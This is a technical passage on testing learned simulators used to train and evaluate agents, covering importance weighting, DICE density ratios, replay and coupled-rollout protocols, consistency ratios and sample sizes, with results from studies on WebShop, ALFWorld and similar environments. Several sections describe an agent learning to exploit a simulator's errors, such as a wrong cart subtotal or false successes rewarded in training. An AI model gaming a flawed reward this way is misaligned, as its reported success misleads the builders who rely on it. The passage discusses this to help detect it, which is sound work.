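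The builders can use the same construction to estimate the simulator's error rate. Suppose a language model guesses the chance that each predicted page is wrong, giving 1% for "Add to cart" and 50% for quantity edits. The builders let the new agent choose actions on the logged pages, have the simulator predict the results, and average the guesses, which gives 25.5%. They then compare the guesses with the simulator's actual errors on the 1,000 held-out transitions. Six of the ten quantity edits were wrong, where five were expected from the guesses, so the correction is $50\times1/1000=0.05$ and the total is again 30.5%. The estimate's standard deviation falls from about 12 points to about 8, and more accurate guesses would lower it further.

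The correction works only if the builders compute it on a part of the log that they didn't use to train the simulator or the agent. Jiang and Li require the target policy and the model to be independent of the transitions in the correction term. A simulator's errors on its own training data are smaller than its errors on new data, and an agent trained in that simulator has adapted to the same data.

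### Why weighting whole sessions fails

Over a session the weights multiply, and so does their spread. In the example, the average squared weight for one step is

$$0.99\times0.505^2+0.01\times50^2\approx25.25.$$

Over ten independent steps, the mean squared importance weight is $25.25^{10}\approx10^{14}$. The effective sample size is the number of logged sessions divided by this figure, so it would take about $10^{14}$ logged sessions to match one session from the new agent.

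In a log of 1,000 ten-step sessions, about 904 contain no quantity edit and have a weight of 0.001. About 91 contain one edit and weigh 0.11, and about four contain two edits and weigh 10.6. The new agent typically makes five edits in ten steps, which the earlier agent did in about one in 40 million sessions. If every session earns a reward of 1, the true value is 1, but importance sampling on this log would typically return about 0.05 because the log lacks the sessions that should supply most of the weight. Step-wise importance sampling does not help when the reward arrives only at the end, as it does in most text tasks.

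Weighted importance sampling divides by the average weight, which prevents extreme values. But the few sessions with the largest weights then determine the result.

Reweighting works worse for real language agents. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, compared language agents with the agents that had produced the logs in four text environments, including ALFWorld and WebShop. The weights of whole sessions spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On one task, where no real score can exceed 1, the doubly robust estimate reached about $6\times10^{20}$.

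### Density ratios

Weighting each held-out error by the density ratio $d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{\beta}(s,a)$ avoids the product over a session's actions. The largest value of this ratio is the concentrability coefficient. The weighting gives $E_{\text{agent}}$ itself, because it corrects the mix of states as well as the mix of actions. In the shop example the ratios stay at 0.505 and 50 however long the sessions are, so 1,000 transitions have an effective sample size of about 40.

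Nobody can read $d^{\pi}$ off the log, but a family of methods called DICE, for distribution correction estimation, estimates the ratio without it. Brița, Bongers and Oliehoek, in *SimuDICE*, describe the best-known member, DualDICE. It takes a function $\nu(s,a)$ and defines

$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\,a'\sim\pi}\left[\nu(s',a')\right].$$

It then looks for the $\nu$ that minimises

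$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\beta}}\left[x(s,a)^2\right]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}\left[\nu(s_0,a_0)\right].$$

When $x$ is averaged over the target policy's rollouts, the $\nu$ terms of neighbouring steps cancel and only the first remains. The last part of the objective therefore equals $\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}[x]$, and the whole objective is

$$\sum_{s,a}\left(\tfrac12\,d^{\beta}(s,a)\,x(s,a)^2-d^{\pi}(s,a)\,x(s,a)\right).$$

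Each term is smallest when $x=d^{\pi}/d^{\beta}$, which is the ratio the builders want.

The calculation needs logged transitions, some starting states, and the target policy's choice of action on each logged next page. It does not need the behaviour probabilities, so the log can come from several unknown people or agents. In very small environments, the calculation can be done with matrices, as Brița (2024) did in an earlier thesis version of *SimuDICE*. In larger ones, neural networks have to represent the functions, and two of them are trained against each other, which can be unstable. Much of the later work on DICE methods has tried to make training more stable. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines estimated ratios with a value estimate and is accurate if either one is.

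Density ratios still require coverage. For a pair that the target policy visits and the log lacks, the term in the sum is just $-d^{\pi}x$, which has no minimum. Density ratios also require different sessions to pass through the same states, because that is how they avoid the product of weights. In most text simulators, the state is the entire session so far, so each state has only one path leading to it, and the density ratio of a step equals the product of weights up to that step. Jiang and Li treat this as the hardest case for off-policy evaluation. The builders have to describe states more coarsely, for example by page type and cart contents, and accept that the ratio is wrong wherever the description leaves out something that matters.

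### Training the simulator on reweighted data

The same weights can go into the simulator's training, so that it fits best where the new agent will use it. If $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on transition $i$, the weighted training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}\,\ell_i.$$

*Learning from Random Demonstrations* (Fang and Lan, 2024) builds this reweighting into a method called ADEPT. ADEPT first trains a simulator on the log. The current policy then acts in the simulator for short rollouts that start from logged states, and a standard algorithm improves the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated steps. Next, ADEPT updates the simulator on the log with weights computed for the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. If the log lacks the behaviour probabilities, ADEPT estimates them by behaviour cloning, which trains a model to imitate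 the logged actions.

Fang and Lan tested ADEPT on nine logs of simulated robots learning to run or hop. ADEPT averaged 61.7 when it used IQL, an algorithm for learning from fixed logs, compared with 47.8 for IQL alone. It averaged 56.6 with SAC, an algorithm that normally needs live interaction, compared with 18.3 for SAC alone. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 55.3, but it scored 97.2 on a log of mediocre hopping, where ADEPT scored 69.6 with IQL and 32.8 with SAC.

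Much of the gain came from the simulated data rather than the weights. On the running task, Fang and Lan also trained the simulator once, without weights. Adding the weights helped SAC on all three logs but helped IQL significantly only on the log of random actions.

Reweighting cannot add information. A simulator that could fit every state-action pair separately would learn the same thing from weighted and unweighted data. The weights matter when the simulator can't fit every pair well, because they make it use more of its capacity for quantity edits and less for "Add to cart". If a few examples have a weight of 50, the simulator may memorise them.

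Brița and colleagues' simulator is a lookup table of logged transitions, which the weights could not improve. They instead use DualDICE to choose which logged state-action pairs the agent practises on, giving more practice to pairs that are more common under the new policy than in the log and to pairs that are common in the log. They tested this on three small grid games. In Taxi, the hardest, the method clearly beat practising on pairs chosen uniformly, often with half as many practice steps. In Cliff Walking the methods did not differ noticeably, and in Frozen Lake theirs did no better than learning from the log without a simulator. The table can replay only logged transitions, so the method never has to predict the outcome of an unseen action.

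Liu, Xiong and colleagues abandoned importance weights in their simulator for language agents, ADWM. It turns each observation into a vector of numbers and generates the next vector by starting from noise and removing it in stages. At each stage, the method steers the result towards observations after which the later actions of the agent under evaluation would be more probable. This shifts the rollout towards the agent without dividing by a behaviour probability. However, a real website's response to a click does not depend on what the agent will do afterwards, so steering can pull the simulated pages away from the real ones even if the underlying model is accurate.

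### When the probabilities are missing

Importance weights need $\beta(a\mid s)$, which many logs do not contain. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, mention systems that combine machine learning with hand-written business rules, whose action probabilities nobody can log. Logs of human actions lack these probabilities too. Behaviour cloning can estimate them, but its errors carry over into the weights. If the cloned model gives quantity edits a probability of 2% instead of 1%, their weight falls from 50 to 25, and the estimated error falls from 30.5% to about 15.5%. The cloned model has the fewest examples of rare actions, which have the largest weights. The weights also cannot correct for anything the logged person knew that the log omits, such as whether a saved card was valid.

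Logs from language agents can be easier to reweight because the model computes a probability for each word it writes. This doesn't help if the agent always picks its most probable output, as many do for reproducibility. Such an agent takes one action in each state with probability 1, so its log contains no alternatives to reweight. Builders who expect to reuse a log should have the agent sample its actions and store the probabilities at the time.

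The action in the log may also differ from what the model wrote. In one ALFWorld session that Liu, Xiong and colleagues traced, the agent was already at the garbage can and wrote "go to garbagecan 1." with a full stop. The game did not offer that command, so the software looked for the available command with the most words in common. Two commands tied, and the software took the first one listed, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The true probability of "go to cabinet 1" is the sum of the probabilities of every text the software would have turned into it, and there are too many to list. The researchers instead used the probability of the model writing "go to cabinet 1" itself.

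The large number of possible actions is another obstacle. One agent may search for "blue desk lamp" and another for "desk lamp, blue", and each query may be missing from the other agent's log. The builders can group actions by what they do, such as "search by product and colour", and estimate each group's probability by sampling the agent many times on the same page. This keeps the weights to a reasonable size, but the reweighting then assumes that the simulator is equally accurate on every action in a group.

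Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, replace exact matching with similarity. They estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers, using human ratings of an older model's answers and automatic ratings of the new ones. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The method weights the old answers so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. These weights replace $\rho$ in a doubly robust formula. With GPT-4 as the new model on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, the average error in the estimated win rate was 0.049 when several small models supplied the automatic ratings, compared with 0.088 for the ordinary doubly robust estimate and 0.414 for importance sampling. Both baselines had to use ratios estimated by a classifier because the models' probabilities were unavailable.

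The method assumes that similar answers have similar rating errors, which is a less safe assumption for a simulator. Typing 5 and typing 50 are nearly identical as text, but the shop may treat them differently. Liu, Xiong and colleagues similarly note that a single negation in an observation can change everything that follows while barely changing its vector. *OTROPE* also covers only single answers, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations and longer tasks to future work.

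### What tests of these methods found

Fu and colleagues built DOPE, the standard benchmark for control tasks. For each task, it provides a log, between 10 and 96 policies, and each policy's true value, measured over at least 1,000 real episodes. The logs cover the policies' behaviour well in one half of the benchmark but often do not in the other. The methods tested include learned simulators and importance sampling with cloned behaviour probabilities. Fu and colleagues also ran policies trained with four methods of learning from logs. The results varied widely from task to task, so a builder could not safely choose a training method without some estimate of each policy's value.

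For language agents, Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared ADWM with five older estimators in six settings. They made four weaker versions of a released agent by replacing a quarter, half, three quarters or all of its actions with random ones. One setting pooled two such families, each consisting of an agent and its weaker versions. The table shows how well each estimator's ranking of the agents matched their ranking by real scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no agreement and −1 is the reverse order.

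| Estimator | Average over six settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM (learned simulator) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Fitted Q-evaluation learns the target policy's value function from the log without simulating any steps. The direct method in this comparison predicted a value from the logged states and ignored the new agent's actions, so it gave all five versions of an agent the same score. Weighted importance sampling appeared to succeed largely because some numbers were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

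Fitted Q-evaluation first scored about 0.9 in every setting under a test procedure from *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019). That procedure mixed in the random actions with a formula whose result falls steadily as their share rises. Real scores also mostly fall as that share rises, so the method ranked the versions well without having learned anything about the agent. Liu, Xiong and colleagues found the flaw and retrained the method separately for each version, and its average score fell to 0.10.

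ADWM's lead is large, but the test is easy, because an estimator does well just by rating random actions as worse. Five of the six settings have only five versions of the agent each, and in one ALFWorld setting the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.91 to 1.00. ADWM's estimates were also far too high. On WebShop, it estimated the unmodified agent's score at 0.484, but the real score was 0.073. In the other ALFWorld setting, it estimated a score of 0.778 for an agent acting entirely at random, whose real score was 0.

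Liu, Xiong and colleagues also compared versions of their simulator from different stages of training. The simulator's errors on held-out data in predicting observations, rewards and the end of a session had no consistent relationship with how accurately it evaluated agents.

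## Replaying the agent's simulated actions in the real environment

A log gives only indirect evidence about an agent that did not produce it. To get direct evidence, the builders have to send the new agent's actions to the real environment and observe the results. They can do this without training the agent there, and a few hundred sessions will often expose a serious problem. Researchers have developed two protocols for this kind of test.

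In a replay, the real environment runs after the simulator has finished:

1. Put the real environment in a task's starting state, let the agent attempt the task there in the normal way, and record whether it succeeds.
2. Start the simulator from the same state and let the agent attempt the same task, seeing only simulated responses.
3. Reset the real environment to the starting state and execute the actions from step 2 in order, without consulting the agent again.
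4. Record whether the real environment counts the result as a success.

In a coupled rollout, the simulator and the real environment run side by side:

1. Run the agent in the real environment for many episodes and call its average total reward $R_1$.
2. Reset the real environment and start the simulator from the same first observations.
3. At every step, show the agent only the simulator's predicted observation, and send the action it chooses to both the simulator and the real environment.
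4. Add up the real environment's rewards and call their average over episodes $R_2$.

If nothing is random, both protocols execute exactly the same actions, because the agent chooses them based only on the simulator's predictions. The practical advantage of the coupled rollout is that the builders can stop it, or correct the simulator, as soon as the predictions differ from the real outcomes.

### Replay results in four text environments

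Li and colleagues replayed sessions from the simulators they had trained on GPT-4o's actions. Their test covered ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (a text game of school science experiments) and TextWorld (which generates short adventure games), with 200 test tasks in each. Seven language-model agents took part. The researchers summarised each result with a consistency ratio:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{\text{success rate of the replayed actions}}{\text{success rate of the agent acting directly in the real environment}}.$$

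The table gives the ratios for the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, with its one-step accuracy on held-out data in the last row.

| Agent | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
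| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| One-step accuracy | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% |

In three of the four environments, the simulated sessions mostly still worked when replayed in the real environment, which is a good result for simulators of this size. One-step accuracy did not predict which environment would be the exception. The simulator was less accurate on TextWorld than on WebShop, but TextWorld had a much higher ratio. Many of the TextWorld mismatches are probably only differences in wording. A second simulator, based on Llama 3.1-8B, averaged 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76. It was slightly less accurate than the Qwen simulator on WebShop's held-out steps but had a better ratio there.

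Li and colleagues blame the low ratios partly on weaker agents, whose odd choices take them away from the situations in the GPT-4o sessions. They write that stronger agents such as GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude reliably exceed 0.90. Their table supports this for ALFWorld and TextWorld, but GPT-5 and Claude fall just short in SciWorld, and all three are well below 0.90 on WebShop, where GPT-5 reaches 0.61. The simulator was trained on GPT-4o's sessions, yet GPT-4o's ratio on WebShop was only 0.56. Gemini won every real TextWorld game but only 76% of the replayed ones.

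The main difficulty on WebShop is that the simulator has to make up the search results. If an agent clicks on a product that the real shop does not list for that query, the rest of the replay fails. When Li and colleagues gave the simulator the real search results at the start of the session, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator had apparently learned how the shop's pages behave and lacked only the catalogue. This is useful for building web simulators because looking up search results on the real site takes little effort and changes nothing there.

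Some of the ratios are based on very few successes. GPT-4o-mini's 0.16 on WebShop comes from a replayed success rate of 0.97%, which is one or two tasks, against a real rate of 5.99%. One more success would have raised the ratio to about 0.25 or higher. With 200 tasks, every success rate should be a multiple of 0.5%, and 0.97% is not. Some runs must therefore cover a different number of tasks, so the two rates in a ratio may not come from exactly the same tasks.

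### What the consistency ratio leaves out

The consistency ratio leaves out the simulator's own verdict on each session, even though that verdict supplies the reward in training. Suppose the shop's builders run 200 tasks and the new agent completes 100 of them on the real site. The simulated sessions and their replays turn out as follows.

| | Replay succeeds | Replay fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator reported success | 84 | 36 |
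| Simulator reported failure | 10 | 70 |

The replayed actions succeed 94 times, so the ratio is 0.94. But 36 of the 120 simulated successes fail on replay, and the agent would have been rewarded for each one in training. The builders should therefore keep the whole table and look first at the share of simulated successes that fail, which is 30% here.

In the published averages for WebShop, the seven agents succeeded in 30.2% of real tasks, 21.8% of simulated ones and 20.1% of replays. The simulator was harder than the real shop, and its success rate was only slightly higher than the replay rate. In TextWorld, the agents succeeded in 99.5% of real games, 99.9% of simulated ones and 91.6% of replays. TextWorld has the higher ratio of replay success to real success, but at least 8% of its simulated games were wins that failed on replay. GPT-4o-mini won every simulated game, and 31% of those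 wins failed on replay.

A ratio above 1 means that the replayed actions succeeded more often than the agent did when acting directly in the real environment. With the Llama simulator, GPT-4o-mini's ratio in ALFWorld was 1.27, but the success rates were 9.7% for replayed actions and 7.7% for direct ones, a difference of about four tasks that could easily be due to chance. Ratios above 1 can also offset real failures elsewhere when ratios are averaged.

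Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, proposed a stricter measure called the pairwise consistency ratio, which is the share of tasks the agent completed in the real environment that it also completed on replay. For GPT-5 on WebShop, the ordinary ratio was 0.91 and the pairwise ratio 0.73. Out of 200 tasks, GPT-5 completed 78 directly and 71 on replay, but only 57 both ways. The ordinary ratio is higher because the 14 tasks completed only on replay offset most of the 21 completed only directly.

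An agent that completes each task half the time at random would have a pairwise ratio of about 0.5 even with a perfect simulator, because its two attempts would often succeed on different tasks. Huang and colleagues avoided this by making the agents always choose their most probable output. If the deployed agent will sample its actions, the builders can run it twice in the real environment, compute the pairwise ratio between those two runs, and use that as the highest score they could reasonably expect.

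Both research groups tested the same published simulator with GPT-5 on WebShop, but they got consistency ratios of 0.61 and 0.91. GPT-5's real success rate also differed, at 51% in one study and 39% in the other. The settings for choosing actions may explain part of these differences. A published consistency ratio is therefore a poor guide to how the same simulator will perform with the builders' own agent and settings.

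Neither ratio covers tasks that the agent fails, and a simulator can be badly wrong about those. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 200 TextWorld games. It won none of the real games but 85 of the simulated ones, so its consistency ratio would be zero divided by zero. After they retrained the simulator to affect an agent's next choice in the same way as the real game, false wins fell to 19. *WALL-SS* (2026), a study of a learned simulator for robots, compared 600 matched pairs of real and simulated episodes. The simulator showed a success in 45 of the 332 episodes in which the real robot failed.

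In robotics, a learned simulator can generate a video of a task succeeding even when the robot's actions would fail. *EVO-WAM* (2026) used a model to generate videos of a robot completing tasks together with the robot's actions, then replayed the actions in a separate simulator that stood in for the real environment. In one case the video showed a stapler reaching a set of scales, but in the replay the stapler stayed on the table. Of 197 attempts whose videos looked successful, 134 succeeded in replay. The paper also tested an automatic check, which takes little compute, of whether the actions matched the video. Replay succeeded for 92 of the 107 attempts that passed the check and 42 of the 90 that did not. A check like this can help builders decide which attempts to replay first, but using it alone would discard many good ones.

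### When replay is too strict

A simulator can still be useful for training even if replays fail, because replayed actions cannot adjust to what the real site shows. Suppose the shop's simulator lists a blue lamp under one product number and the real site lists it under another. The replay fails because it clicks a number that does not exist on the real site. An agent trained in that simulator would read the real page and click the right lamp.

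Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained one agent on 1,000 successful real sessions and another on 1,000 sessions that the simulator had judged successful. The two agents did equally well in SciWorld. On WebShop, the simulated sessions were about as useful as the real ones, even though the replays were much worse. But both agents learned only by copying successful sessions, so they had no simulated reward to exploit.

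### Training on several agents' sessions

If a simulator fails because the new agent acts differently from the logged one, training it on logs from several agents should help. Li and colleagues tested this in SciWorld with two simulators, each trained on 4,000 sessions. One used only GPT-4o's sessions, and the other used 1,000 each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

| Agent | In the mixed log? | Ratio, GPT-4o log | Ratio, mixed log |
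|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | No | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The table gives only weak support for Li and colleagues' conclusion that varied behaviour in the log is crucial for simulators that must serve new agents. The whole improvement for the unseen agents comes from GPT-4o-mini, and the other three have an average ratio of 0.94 with either simulator. GPT-4o-mini's replayed success rate rose from 6.2% to 10.3%, or about eight more games out of 200, a difference that chance could produce. GPT-4-turbo's change from 1.06 to 1.16 is an improvement only if a ratio above 1 is good. Claude's ratio fell, even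 though its sessions were in the mixed log.

The averages also depend on the calculation method. In this experiment, Li and colleagues averaged the agents' ratios, so GPT-4o-mini's few successes count as much as Gemini's many. In their main experiment, they divided the average replayed success rate by the average real one. With that method, the unseen agents' average rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.

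The effect is clearer in the simulated success rates. The unseen agents succeeded in 37.2% of tasks in the real environment, 25.9% in the simulator trained only on GPT-4o, and 43.5% in the mixed one. The simulator went from too hard to somewhat too easy, while the replayed success rate hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%.

Varied logs may still help. Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, followed Li and colleagues' advice on a much larger scale, collecting 239,403 sessions from twelve language models. However, the study compares simulators on held-out sessions by text overlap, so it does not show whether the variety improves replay.

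### Coupled rollouts and return retention

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, which the AI company announced in June 2026, turns the coupled rollout into a benchmark. Its main score is return retention,

$$\frac{R_2}{R_1},$$

the fraction of its real performance that a policy keeps when it sees only the simulator's predictions. A retention of 1 means that the predictions led the policy to do as well as the real observations did. The benchmark has 125 tracks, each a fixed task with its own policy. They include 49 Atari games, 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm and 19 standard control tasks.

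The simulator only has to build an internal state from real observations, predict the next state after an action, and turn the state into a picture, so simulators that output only video can be tested this way. Tests that use the simulator for planning also require the planner to score the simulator's internal states. Reka estimates that planning takes around 10,000 simulated rollouts for every real step, whereas a coupled rollout takes one prediction.

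The ratio can be misleading when rewards can be negative. In Acrobot, a control task, the agent loses a point for every step until it swings a jointed arm up to a certain height. An agent that scores −100 with real observations and −200 with predicted ones has a ratio of 2, although it did worse with the predicted ones. Reka fixes a range of scores for every track and uses it to normalise the returns. A builder can do the same by subtracting the lowest possible return from both $R_1$ and $R_2$.

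Reka trains each policy until it performs well, then freezes it so that people submitting simulators cannot change it. This makes results comparable, because simulators tested months apart are run with the same policy. It also matters because a policy trained inside a simulator may have learned to avoid that simulator's errors, so the test would miss them. The policy must perform well because a random policy earns the same reward whatever it observes, and would give every simulator a retention of about 1.

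Most builders will use the simulator to train an agent, which changes the policy, so testing one frozen policy is not enough. The shop could freeze its earlier agent, which adds items with a button, and measure a retention close to 1. Because that agent never types a quantity, the test could not reveal the subtotal error that the new agent would learn to exploit. To test for such errors, the builders need to repeat the coupled rollout after each round of training with a copy of the new agent, frozen only for that test.

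Retention also counts only real rewards. A simulator with observations good enough to guide the policy can score 1 and still be dangerous to train in if it predicts success too often. Reka records the gap between predicted and real rewards separately, and anyone who plans to train in the simulator should give that gap at least as much weight as retention.

Reka's announcement contains no scores. In a later version, whose leaderboard opened on 28 July 2026, the simulator has to choose among recorded action sequences from a shared starting state. Reka no longer mentions return retention or re-anchoring, its method for handling randomness. It acknowledges that the new test does not capture how an agent behaves over a long session in which it keeps reacting. The coupled rollout was meant to measure that, and it is a reasonable protocol, but there is no published evidence yet that its scores predict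 anything.

### Finding the first step that differs

A success rate shows how often simulated sessions fail in reality but not where the simulator went wrong. To find where, the builders compare the simulated and real responses step by step and note the first step with a difference that matters to the task. On a shopping site, differences in the cart's contents, the prices or the available buttons matter, while differences in wording don't.

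In a TextWorld game from Huang and colleagues, the agent had to unlock a door, take a lettuce from the refrigerator and put it on the stove. It finished the real game in eight steps. In Li and colleagues' Llama simulator, its first seven actions were the same and the responses were equivalent, but at step 8 it walked south into the living room instead of using the stove. When it tried to return, the simulator replied that there was no way north. The agent wandered between the two rooms until it reached the 50-step limit, and at one point the simulator described the living room as the bedroom.

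The simulator's first clear error came at step 9, after the agent had already made a different choice. Small differences in wording probably caused that change. An agent can also choose differently between two runs of the real game, so a different action is much weaker evidence of a simulator error than a different response to the same action.

The first differing step also gives the number that the log could only estimate. Let $D$ be the number of replayed sessions with a difference that matters, and let $\tau_i$ be the step at which session $i$ first differs, or its full length if it never does. The error rate on the agent's own actions is then approximately

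$$\hat E=\frac{D}{\sum_i\tau_i}.$$

In the two-action example, the simulator was wrong on 30.5% of the new agent's steps. If the builders replay 200 simulated sessions of ten steps, stopping each at its first difference from the real environment, about 195 will differ, and the replays will cover about 638 steps, or 3.2 per session. The estimated error rate is then $195/638\approx0.305$, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Reweighting 1,000 logged transitions gave the same estimate with a standard deviation of 12 points.

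The estimate uses only steps up to the first difference, because later actions respond to a situation that exists only in the simulator. For example, after the simulator shows a product that doesn't exist, the next five clicks may all fail on the real site, and counting them as five errors would exaggerate the problem. The builders should also sort the first differences by type of action. If 190 of the 195 follow quantity edits, the builders should fix how the simulator handles those edits.

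Differences in session length are another useful sign. Huang and colleagues tested four small agents in WebShop. Real sessions took 8 to 17 steps on average and never reached the 50-step limit, while 82% to 97% of simulated sessions did. The researchers suggest two explanations: the simulator failed to signal a completed purchase, and the agents got stuck in loops on long pages. Checking where the simulated sessions first went wrong could help distinguish between them.

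### Resetting the real environment

Replay depends on the real environment starting from the same state each time. Text games are programs, so they are easy to reset. An online shop needs a copy of its site with a saved database, a fresh customer account, fixed stock levels and a fixed date, since a sale that ended overnight would make a correct prediction look wrong. To check the reset, the builders can record real sessions, reset the environment, and execute the same actions again. If only 90% of successful real sessions succeed the second time, even a perfect simulator would score about 0.90.

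A copy of the site may itself differ from the live site. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026) checked for such differences after rebuilding real robot tasks in a physics simulator. For each task, it executed the actions from ten successful and ten failed real recordings in the rebuilt version, and reported the agreement for successes and failures separately. Including failures matters because a copy of a site that accepts every order would reproduce all the successes. Ten matches out of ten is still modest evidence, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate is 26%.

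Replay should not run on a live account. The agent chose its actions for the simulated page, and the real page may be different. A click on "Confirm" that closed a harmless message in the simulator might place an order on the real site. In a coupled rollout, the software can compare the two pages before each purchase or deletion and stop if they differ. It should also stop when a button is missing, because substituting the nearest match would hide the difference the test is meant to detect.

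### Random environments

A correct simulator can still fail the replay test if the real environment is random. Suppose that one page load in twenty fails on the real site. A ten-step session then avoids a failure only $0.95^{10}\approx60\%$ of the time, so about 40% of replays would break even if the simulator had predicted the usual pages perfectly. If the environment has a random seed, the builders can hold it constant. Otherwise, they can run each action sequence several times in the real environment and compare its success rate there with its success rate in repeated simulations.

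Reka's original answer was re-anchoring, in which the evaluator gives the simulator the real history so far at fixed intervals, and the simulator updates its internal state. The policy still receives only predictions. If the real search engine returned a different but equally valid list of lamps, the simulator receives that list at the next anchor and the session can continue. The real search results that Li and colleagues supplied on WebShop worked similarly.

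The interval between anchors has a large effect on the result. If a simulator makes an error on 4% of steps, it has an 82% chance of getting through five steps without one and a 44% chance of getting through twenty. Frequent anchors make any simulator look better, so two scores are comparable only if the interval was the same. Reka set the interval itself for this reason. The right interval depends on the intended use. If the agent will train on simulated rollouts of twenty steps, a test with an anchor every five steps is too easy.

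### How many sessions to run

For a single success rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At a success rate of 50%, a margin of ten percentage points requires about 100 tasks, a margin of five requires about 380, and a margin of two requires about 2,400.

A ratio needs more tasks, because both of its parts are uncertain. If $p_1$ is the real success rate, $p_2$ the replayed one and $\delta$ the acceptable relative error, the number of tasks is roughly

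$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96}{\delta}\right)^2\left(\frac{1-p_1}{p_1}+\frac{1-p_2}{p_2}\right).$$

The table applies this to a true ratio of 0.9 and a relative error of 10%.

| Agent's real success rate | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 130 |
| 50% | 850 |
| 20% | 3,300 |
| 6% | 12,700 |

These figures treat the direct run and the replay as independent, but both use the same tasks, so the true requirement is usually somewhat lower. With 200 tasks and a 50% success rate, a measured ratio of 0.9 is compatible with true ratios from about 0.73 to 1.11. On the same assumptions, GPT-5's 0.61 on WebShop has an interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.78, so its shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini's 0.49 in SciWorld has an interval of 0.25 to 0.94, which is too wide to be of much use.

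Estimating the share of false successes requires enough sessions that fail in the real environment. In *WALL-SS*, there were 45 false successes among 332 real failures, a rate of 13.6% with a published interval of 9% to 19%. The simple formula, which treats episodes as independent, would give 10% to 17%. The published interval is wider, as one would expect if episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The builders should therefore spread their sessions over many tasks instead of repeating a few.

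The number of episodes needed to measure return retention depends on how much the policy's return varies. If the standard deviation of the return is half its average, 100 coupled episodes are enough to estimate $R_2$ to within about 10%, and about 380 are enough to estimate it to within 5%. The builders need to measure $R_1$ only once for each frozen policy and can reuse it for every version of the simulator.

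For a weak agent, the first differing step is usually the better measure. An agent that completes 6% of its tasks succeeds in only about 12 of 200 sessions, but all 200 contain steps to compare. In the two-action example, 200 sessions were enough to estimate the error rate to within four percentage points, and that calculation did not use the success rate.

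## Comparing different actions from the same starting state

A replay tests one action on every page, the one the agent chose there. As training goes on, the agent will try other actions on the same pages, and a replay of today's agent contains nothing about them. To test several actions in one situation, the builders can save the real environment and come back to it:

1. Bring the real environment to a chosen state and save that state.
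2. Execute one action and record the result.
3. Restore the saved state and execute a different action. Repeat this for every action on the list.
4. Give the simulator the same history with each action in turn, and compare each prediction with what that action really did.

This is a branching test because every action starts a new branch from the same point. Suppose the shop saves a cart holding two lamps at 30 dollars each, with 40 lamps in stock.

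| Action | Real result | Simulator's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Press "Checkout" | Order summary, 60 dollars | Order summary, 60 dollars |
| Type 3 | Three lamps, 90 dollars | Three lamps, 60 dollars |
| Type 0 | Empty cart | Zero lamps, 60 dollars |
| Type 50 | Stock warning, still two lamps | Fifty lamps, 60 dollars |

The earlier agent nearly always pressed "Checkout" here, so the held-out test would contain little besides the first row, which the simulator gets right.

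### Why the starting state has to be the same

Two logged steps with different actions usually began from different carts. Comparing their results mixes the effect of the action with the difference between the carts. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, write the result of an action near a given state as

$$y(s,a)=u(s)+Ba+\epsilon,$$

where $u(s)$ is the part that depends only on the state, $B$ is the effect of the action and $\epsilon$ is noise. For two actions $a$ and $a'$ from the same state,

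$$y(s,a)-y(s,a')=B(a-a')+(\epsilon-\epsilon').$$

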